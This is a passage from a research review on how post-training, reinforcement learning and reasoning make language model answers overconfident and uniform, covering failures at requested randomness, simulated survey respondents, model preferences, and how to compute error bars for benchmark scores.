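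| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 4% | 23% |

The tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers as the base models, so we would expect some increase in confident errors. The share of confident answers that were wrong is therefore better evidence than the number. For the base models, that share was 3% or 4%, about what we would expect at a confidence of 0.95 or more. After tuning, it was between 11% and 26%. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

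Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's turn and the model's. To test whether the template caused the additional confident errors, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models a bare question-and-answer prompt instead. The models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

Huang and colleagues' counts show that both the trained weights and the template matter, and that their relative importance varies by model. This is weaker than their own conclusion that most of the effect lies in the weights. For LLaMA-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 with the template, but only to 108 without it, so about 85% of the increase depended on the template. That share was about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. The prompt without the template also lacked the two worked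 examples that the base models received.

Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. It starts from the LLaMA-3.1-8B base model, and its developers published every intermediate version. They first trained it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses where one is marked as better, and finally used reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout.

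| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Each training stage made the first token more predictable and the confident answers less reliable. The reward formula can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on examples, which uses no reward, had already quadrupled the confident errors.

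The most likely token pulls ahead only in the network's late layers. Huang and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which token would be most likely if the network stopped there. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two tokens stayed near zero through about 85% of the layers and then grew past 4 within three layers. The pattern was nearly the same for confident correct answers, so the timing doesn't help detect errors. The final gap is large partly because they selected only answers that ended with high confidence.

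The middle layers carry some information about correctness despite the flat readings. Simple classifiers trained on layers 16 and 24 of Mistral-7B versions distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81.

Most of the confident errors were also stable under sampling. With ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's came back as the same wrong answer. At temperature 1, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, a larger drop than expected from the confidence scores. A four-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a probability of 81% at temperature 1, but Mistral's samples agreed on the leading answer only 53% of the time. Longer responses could explain the difference.

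Checks based on disagreement between samples miss errors that a model repeats. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51, close to chance, for tuned ones.

Huang and colleagues got better results from the entropy of the final layer's output, which can still differ between answers when the top token has a probability above 0.95. Among confident answers, its AUROC was 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B, only slightly above the 0.661 and 0.723 obtained from the answer's probability alone. Discarding the least certain fifth of Mistral's confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%, whether they were ranked by entropy or by probability.

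They also propose a change to DPO. For each pair of responses, DPO's loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where m is β times the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the better response and the worse one. The loss keeps falling as m grows. The push to widen the gap weakens, from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4, but it never reaches zero. (This assumes that the data never disagree about a pair. If raters preferred one response only 70% of the time, the average loss would be smallest at an m of about 0.85.) The modified version caps m at 3.8, or lower where the original model was uncertain, and a pair that reaches the cap has no further effect.

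On Mistral-7B, the cap made little difference after one pass through the preference data, with 1,591 confident errors against 1,630 for standard DPO. After eight passes, the model had 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a 35.3% reduction. It had about 1,600 before either kind of training, so the cap mostly keeps prolonged training from adding errors and leaves the existing ones in place.

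These results come from short factual answers by fairly small open models, graded by a program that matched strings. The matching seems sound for confident errors, since two annotators confirmed 493 of a sample of 500. A bigger complication is that accuracy in the main comparison fell by 8 to 11 points after tuning, so the tuned models made more errors that could be confident ones. But their total number of errors rose by less than a quarter, far too little to explain a tenfold increase in confident errors.

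Some of the figures also conflict. A breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising after tuning, and Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 in the template test. The effect has the same direction throughout, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Reinforcement learning and falling entropy

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues drew 32 samples per mathematics question from several models before and after such training. They computed the entropy of the final answers with the same formula used for tokens, replacing token probabilities with each answer's share of the samples. This entropy fell in every model and benchmark pairing they tested, while accuracy rose.

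For ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This is equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Yet the average entropy of its individual tokens rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.52. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO changed in the same way. Because final answers can become more predictable while individual tokens become less so, an evaluator can't use token entropy alone to judge how concentrated the answers are.

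*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports a compatible pattern in Qwen3-14B trained with DAPO. Tokens that were already uncertain tended to become more uncertain, and the rest hardly changed.

When a question has one right answer, a model's answers usually become less varied as it improves, so lower answer entropy is not a fault in itself. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes successful learning, where probability moves from wrong solutions to right ones, from the loss of distinct valid solutions.

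Wu and colleagues did find losses on questions where correct answers had been rare. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt, while the model it started from solved only 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL solved 30% and the original model 40%. Across all their tests, with at least a thousand attempts per question for each model, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved.

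Under the reward formula, equally correct responses should keep their relative odds, so the objective alone doesn't explain these losses. But training relies on sampled responses. In a common method called GRPO, the model produces a group of responses to each problem, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above the group's average. A correct response can get this boost only when the model produces it, so common ones get it more often than rare ones.

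Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and identified the tokens in above-average responses as the main cause of falling entropy. A common safeguard for keeping training stable makes this worse. GRPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a limit, typically 20% per update, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. When Jin and colleagues set the upper limit to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing. DAPO also uses a higher upper limit, which may partly explain why token entropy rose in the models trained with it.

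Training also made the model's probabilities less informative about whether a response was correct. Before training, correct responses had clearly higher average token probabilities than incorrect ones. Training raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. Rewarding entropy in the training objective reduced this effect, while penalizing entropy strengthened it.

When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its original level during training, the model's final accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, was higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. They tested only one model, but their result suggests that some of the concentration is a side effect of the training recipe. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other suspected causes, including repeated use of old samples and premature confidence at a few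 important decision points.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the first token of its response no longer settles the matter. The probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is now an average over all the chains of reasoning $c$ that the model might produce:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

By the end of a chain of reasoning, one answer often has nearly all the probability, but different chains can lead to different answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning makes its answers more consistent if every chain leads to that answer, but more varied if only 70% do, even if the answer is certain by the end of each chain.

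A chain of thought can make one answer very likely early on. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures this by cutting a chain off partway, sampling new continuations and counting how many reach the original answer. Wrong answers were sometimes at least as stable as correct ones, and in some chains nearly all continuations reached the same wrong answer even when the cut came near the start.

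Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models to isolate the effect of reasoning, since the same weights can answer with or without it. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter models answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are the same, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

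With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model's match rate for wrong answers rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of distinct answers it gave across the benchmark fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA's four-option questions, the larger model's match rate rose from 0.61 to 0.74.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from a different set of questions. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes produced at least two errors. One comparison had too few such questions, but the other nine all still showed the increase. Results for single benchmarks are noisy and both models belong to one family, but the consistent increase is good evidence that reasoning can make errors more uniform.

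On other tasks, reasoning made answers less consistent. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 1,192 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, asking each question three times at a temperature of 0.8. Turning reasoning on reduced agreement across the three runs by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tested small open models on questions about city geography and found that reasoning did not make them more consistent over ten runs. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B sometimes rejected a trap in the questions about Hanoi and sometimes fell for it completely.

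These findings are compatible with Althoubi's, which concern only whether wrong answers match each other. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so reasoning can't make them match more often. It can still lower overall agreement by making the model split between yes and no on a question it had answered consistently. The type of task may matter too. Many chains of reasoning about a mathematics problem can reach the same result, right or wrong, whereas an answer about a scan depends heavily on what the model detects in the image. Hong and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy on their yes-or-no questions very little.

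The amount of reasoning also matters. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which forcing a model to keep reasoning past its natural stopping point raised the entropy of its answers and lowered its accuracy. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning goes with more varied errors. A model can therefore give more consistent wrong answers with reasoning than without it, but its answers can become more varied again when it reasons for too long.

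## Prompts that have no single right answer

A model that answers a question with a right answer the same way every time may be repeating something it learned, whether true or false. Models are often just as consistent when there is no right answer to learn. A model asked to pick a number at random, or to decide which of two strangers a robot should help first, may give the same reply hundreds of times.

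### Asking for a random answer

Requests for a random answer are easy to test because the prompt specifies the correct distribution of answers. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each probability. At a requested 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2% of calls. All eight models went from almost always answering "0" when the requested probability was just below 50% to almost always answering "1" when it was just above. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made no real difference.

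A step function is the best policy for a different task, which is guessing. Suppose an outcome is "1" with probability p, and a model answers "1" with probability r. The answer matches the outcome with probability

$$rp + (1-r)(1-p)$$

This is linear in r, so the best r is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 when p is above it. At p = 0.49, a model that always answers "0" is right 51% of the time, while one that mixes its answers as instructed is right 50.02% of the time. Training that scores one answer at a time could therefore teach a model to always give the most likely answer.

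Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on seven target distributions, with 200 calls each at temperature 1. One target was "always 5", which the model met exactly. On each of the other six, it gave a single answer in more than 94% of calls. Asked for 70% A and 30% B, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction affected only which answer it repeated. Asked for an even mixture of 1s and 5s with nothing in between, it gave only 1s.

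Raising the temperature doesn't help because the gap between the logits for A and B is too large. Adding the 70/30 instruction widened it from 6.5 to 14.75. With that gap, the model produces a B about once in 2.5 million draws at temperature 1. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14.75/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in Gemini and Qwen3 models. The models failed statistical tests when asked to draw evenly spread whole numbers, evenly spread decimals and numbers from a bell curve, with 1,024 independent calls for each distribution. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B gave only 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. The order of the options could also change which one a model favoured. Models tended to pick "up" from the list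 "left, right, up, down, fire", but "left" and "right" when the list began with "up, down".

Favoring certain answers can do practical harm when a task calls for random choice. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. It chose server C 70% of the time, B 30%, and A and D almost never. An attacker who had watched for a while could target the least guarded server and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the inspections were uniformly random.

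Post-training makes the problem worse, as it does for factual questions. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) found larger errors in an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model than in the LLaMA model it came from. Gu and colleagues read the probabilities for a random digit directly and found that the reasoning model OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on 3, while its base model put no more than 14% on any digit.

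Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to another answer to match the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always answers A when the target is A 70% of the time. Across five targets, the average error rose from about 0.2 in three base models to between 0.34 and 0.54 in their tuned versions. The prompts differed, with three worked examples for the base models and none for the tuned ones. But when the team kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from Qwen2.5's tuning, the error still rose from 0.20 to 0.46.

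Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers is the cause. It can't be the only one, because one of the three tuned models, Mistral-7B, reportedly had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OLMo-2 got worse at every stage of post-training, starting with supervised fine-tuning.

The collapse is more severe in some models than in others. In the same work by Jang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100, while GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers and gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to the 70/30 target, giving the leading answer 77% of the time, but it gave one answer 94.5% of the time when the target was 50/30/20.

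### Describing a distribution and producing it

GPT-4o could describe distributions that its answers across separate calls did not match. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one answer per call, including some that told the model about its bias, and the average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 answers in one call, the average error fell to 0.03.

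Separate calls contain the same prompt and no record of one another, so the only way to get 70% A across calls is for A to have a probability of 0.7 within each call. When a model writes a list of answers in one call, each answer can also depend on the ones before it, so the proportions can be right even if every step is nearly certain, as when the model writes seven As followed by three Bs without any randomness.

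Yang and Zhang's experiments fit this explanation. When they requested two answers per call, each with a 49% chance of being "1", the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The average was about right, although neither answer was random. When they requested ten answers per call, each with a 15% chance of being "1", the number of "1"s in most models' lists clustered heavily around one. Independent draws would give exactly one "1" in only 35% of lists.

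Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave its lists of 20 answers in nearly the same order every time. For a fair coin, it alternated heads and tails. Ten such lists contain 200 answers but are closer to one list copied ten times than to 200 separate draws. Lists don't always improve the proportions of answers either. Renda and colleagues, who mostly used base models with examples in the prompt, got better results from single draws because longer lists tended to become repetitive.

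Following a sampling procedure doesn't give a model the randomness it lacks. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose a number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o chose numbers from 0.23 to 0.65, so it followed the rule correctly and answered A every time. Gu and colleagues instead put a real random number in each prompt, and Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters then matched both an even spread and a bell curve. These models could convert the numbers, but the variety in their answers came from the changing prompts.

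### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of people in surveys, a method called silicon sampling. They give the model a short description of a person, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as one respondent's answer. This works only if the model's answers vary the way answers vary among people who fit the description.

Jang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o answer 20 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys as five personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The model answered each question 50 times as each persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and persona, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 the most common answer came up more than 90% of the time. Many real people share the same six attributes but disagree with each other, although any one of them might well be that consistent.

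If each persona always gives its group's most common answer, the error in the overall total depends on how opinion splits within each group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 70% of one and 60% of the other agree with a statement. True agreement is 65%, but the simulated figure is 100%. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the simulated total is 50%, which is correct, but everyone in one simulated group agrees and everyone in the other disagrees. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the simulated people resemble real ones.

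Comparisons with real surveys show both problems. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated respondents varied less than real ones on every World Values Survey item it used. Overall, the simulated answers had about 24% of the variance of the human ones, partly because models gave uniform answers about serious moral transgressions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) finds that models could barely predict individuals' answers across 30 European countries, and that a regional average from survey data predicted country means better than the models did. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, reports that a model can match average human answers well without reproducing the correlations between people's answers to different questions.

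More calls can't fix this. If an evaluator sends one prompt 200 times and gets 200 identical replies, that is evidence that the model rarely gives any other answer, since an answer with a probability of 1.5% would appear at least once in about 95% of such tests. But it isn't evidence of how 200 people would have answered. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes a small version of the problem. When two simulated respondents happen to have the same profile and the model decodes greedily, the survey has in effect sampled the same individual twice.

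If only the distribution of a population's answers matters, asking the model to estimate it directly works better than pooling answers from personas. Over 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found an error of 0.46 for GPT-4o's pooled persona answers and 0.22 for a single direct request. Basing the personas on the people who had actually answered each question did not help. But Pew publishes its results, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and its estimates could be worse for a population that has not been studied.

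One method for studies that need individual replies is to vary the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error by 21%, to 0.36, and brought the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real one. Changing only spacing, punctuation and an opening phrase had almost no effect on a persona's answers. Many of the steady answers therefore depended on how the evaluator laid out and worded the question.

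### Steady opinions, values and self-reports

Evaluators also ask models about their own opinions, values and preferences, and a model can give the same reply every time even when its preference is weak. When Yang and Zhang asked for "sun" or "moon" with equal probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders of the words. When they lowered the requested probability of "sun" to 49% and listed it first, the model never chose it, so its earlier preference had only broken a tie. Repeated sampling shows which option a model favors, but to measure how strongly the model favors it, evaluators have to find out what it takes to reverse the choice.

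There is still a good case for taking steady choices seriously, because they affect users whether or not they reflect any conviction. A model that gives the same answer 100 times out of 100 has a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions), at least for that prompt. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, asked four models whom a robot should help first. In English dilemmas between a high-status person and a low-status one, DeepSeek R1 chose the high-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90%, so a buyer choosing between these two models would also be choosing which person the robot usually helps first.

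It is harder to tell how far the disposition extends. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives a sensible minimum test, which is whether the choice stays the same when the options change labels or places. If it flips, the model is responding to how the prompt presents the options. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) applies this test to questions about what a model would rather be, comparing each pair of attributes in a fresh conversation, in both orders and under several framings.

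Evaluators should report results for the two option orders separately. If they average the orders, a model that always picks the first option appears to choose each option 50% of the time, just as an indifferent model would. The title of *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns of this. Choices should also be consistent across pairs, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites findings that models' preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and suggests that a single model may combine several rankings.

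Results so far partly support the dispositional reading. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting studies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became closer to random after they corrected for the order and labels of the options, whereas Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open questions. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 expressed consistent preferences across the conditions of one experiment. In another experiment, no model's self-reports stayed stable when the prompt changed in ways that kept its meaning. Inconsistent answers are easier to interpret than consistent ones. In the *Hot Mess* study, Sonnet 4 switched between answers about being disconnected, which was enough to rule out a settled answer to that wording.

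Moral dilemmas provide the most detailed evidence. Ng and Kasneci ran each of 576 combinations of model, dilemma, language and prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, and in 52.4% of them every answer was the same. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 87.5% of cases that set many people against few, but in only 43.8% of those that set young against old. Whether its steady answers favoured the higher- or lower-status person depended on the setting. It usually favoured the lower-status person in care settings, such as a rehabilitation session that either a chief executive or a homeless patient could have, but favoured the higher-status one in service settings, such as rebooking a celebrity or an ordinary traveller.

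A prompt to reason step by step cut the share of unanimous results from 59% to 27%, so consistency depended on the prompt. Ng and Kasneci always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first, so some of the unanimous results could reflect the order of the options. Order can't explain all of them, because 64 of the 302 favoured the second option.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs of the original story for 96.1% of the conflicts. When another model retold each story from a different point of view, GPT-4.1's verdict changed 17.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed 22.8% of the time. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found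 the central conflict intact in every one.

Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. That test used only 100 original stories, chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts, so it probably contained more ambiguous cases than the full collection.

Verdicts changed much less often in clear cases than in ambiguous ones. Across all the rewritings, verdicts that blamed the other person changed 8.9% of the time, while those that blamed nobody changed 54% (another passage gives 30%). Stories that had produced more varied verdicts over repeated samples were also more likely to flip, though the correlation was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and at most 0.49 for the other models. Getting the same verdict over repeated samples is therefore some evidence that it will survive rewriting, but far too weak to replace testing with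 rewritten stories.

An evaluator can use cases with a clear answer as a control for ambiguous ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses the MoralChoice dataset, which includes both clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and ambiguous ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. If a model gives the same answer every time in both kinds of case, the evaluator can't tell from that consistency alone whether an answer reflects a firm judgment or a forced one.

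It also helps to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "equal" and "depends" to the two options in each dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that much of the apparent tendency to assign blame came from the answer format. When they removed the requirement to give a verdict, 21% of responses to the original stories assigned no blame, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

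## What steady and varying answers do to benchmark scores

Developers usually publish a benchmark score as a single number, such as 70%. That number would have been different if the model had drawn other answers to the same questions, or if the benchmark's creators had picked other questions of the same kind. Repeated sampling averages out the luck in the answers but not in the choice of questions, so how much it helps depends on how steady the model's answers are.

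### Where the error in a score comes from

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gave the first clear account of this for language models. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, because people usually read a score as a measure of a skill rather than of success on those particular questions.

Pick a question at random from the pool and grade one answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). The grade is 1 with probability p, the model's accuracy, so its variance is p(1 − p). On one particular question with success rate q, the variance of the grade is q(1 − q), and the average of this over the pool is the within-question variance. The between-question variance is the variance of q itself. Writing E for an average over questions,

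$$E[q(1-q)] = p - E[q^2], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(q) = E[q^2] - p^2$$

and adding the two gives

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + E[q(1-q)]$$

Accuracy alone fixes the total, and the steadiness of the answers decides how it divides. If a benchmark has N questions and the model answers each one K times, averaging divides the within-question part by K. The squared standard error of the score is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{K}\right)$$

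The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's accuracy over the whole pool. The table gives it in percentage points for three models, each with 70% accuracy on a benchmark of 500 questions. The middle row uses the Beta(p, 1 − p) curve that Wang fitted to real success rates, which makes the two parts of the variance equal.

| Model | 1 sample | 10 samples | Unlimited samples |
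|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on 30% | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Success rates follow Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 2.05 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Success rate of 0.7 on every question | 2.05 | 0.65 | 0 |

Extra samples help only on mixed questions, not stable ones. For the model in the middle row, ten samples already give nearly all the improvement that sampling can. Using the same 5,000 answers to cover 5,000 different questions would cut the standard error to 0.65 for all three models, so new questions are more useful than extra samples when an evaluator can get them. Often they can't, because each new question also needs a reliable answer key.

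A common mistake is to treat all 5,000 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.65 for every model. The formula shows that this is too small by a factor of about three for the perfectly steady model, because its ten answers to a question carry no more information than one. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then computing the standard error from the 500 averages.

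Related questions, like repeated answers, make a score look more precise than it is if they are counted as independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled.

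The opposite mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as the error bar. This spread captures only how much a model's answers to the same question vary, so a model that always gave the same answers would get an error bar of zero. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for calculating its error bars this way. Such error bars are right only if the benchmark's questions are the only ones that matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are all public.

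Even so, scores vary enough between runs to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models ten times each on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools). The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in the scaffold it had trained with, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, as the Beta curve predicts. The difference between two runs of that system would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a claimed improvement of two or three points, based on one run of each system, could easily be luck.

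### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most evaluators want to know which of two models is better. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and comparing them question by question cancels much of that luck. The squared standard error of the difference between models A and B is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_A - q_B) + \frac{E[q_A(1-q_A)] + E[q_B(1-q_B)]}{K}\right)$$

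When two models are compared on the same questions, the between-question part of the error depends only on the differences between their average scores on each question. It is small if the same questions are hard for both models. The within-question parts don't cancel, because each model's random draws are independent of the other's. Pairing therefore reduces the between-question error, which extra samples per question can't do, but extra samples are still needed to reduce the within-question error.

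Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions and both models have success rates following Beta(0.7, 0.3), with a correlation of 0.9. The last two columns give the smallest true difference, equal to 2.8 standard errors, that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Standard error, 1 sample | Standard error, 10 samples | Detectable difference, 1 sample | Detectable difference, 10 samples |
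|---|---|---|---|---|
| As two separate scores | 2.90 | 2.15 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Question by question | 2.15 | 0.92 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that real benchmarks behave much like this. In paired comparisons, the within-question part was usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. The ratio was about a sixth on SWE-bench Verified for two versions of one model that were trained differently from the same checkpoint.

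On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an evaluator comparing the separate scores of two models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone or averaging alone reduces the required gap to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. When each model has answered each question only once, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example above, the two figures are 2.15 and 2.05.

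Miller rearranges the formula to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs. Detecting a difference δ four times out of five takes about 7.85/δ² times the expression in the large brackets. Miller's example assumes success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no within-question variance. Miller calculates that a 3-point difference would take 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference. The assumptions give 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough. The advice still holds for any benchmark that samples each answer once, since within-question variance raises the number needed.

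### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against lowering the temperature until answers stop varying, even if the variation adds error.

If a model's success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, every success rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. Accuracy stays at 50% and the total variance at 1/4, but all of the variance is now between questions. A single run has the same error as before, but the evaluator can no longer reduce it by sampling each question more times. Moving to temperature 0 can also change accuracy. If the success rates are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the score rises from 67% to 75%.

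Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, match this account. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the error in paired comparisons came from the answers, while at 0.2 most of it came from the questions, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature didn't reduce the total error, even with pairing, because it can widen the gap between two models on a question. If one model has a success rate of 0.55 on a question and another has 0.45, they differ by 0.1. Close to temperature 0, the first is always right and the second always wrong, so the difference becomes 1.

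For agents, a low temperature may not even make runs more alike. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1 to 0 in the simpler of their two scaffolds, its accuracy fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 percentage points. The numerical noise described earlier still made runs diverge, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and each early difference changed what the agent saw and did next.

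When the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, evaluators can do better by using the probability of the correct token as the score for that question. This gives the q they would get from unlimited samples, without changing the temperature.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. This is a good approximation when there are many questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that it is poor when there are few. If a model answers all 20 questions of a benchmark correctly, the estimated variance is zero and the interval contains only 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval extends to 105%.

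Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They call the results for small benchmarks a fairly catastrophic failure. That seems too strong for 100 questions, and Wang considers the normal approximation adequate above that number, but the criticism is fair for 20 or 30 questions.

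A simple replacement is the Wilson interval. With $\hat p$ for the observed share of correct answers and z = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/N}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}\right)$$

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely gives almost the same range.

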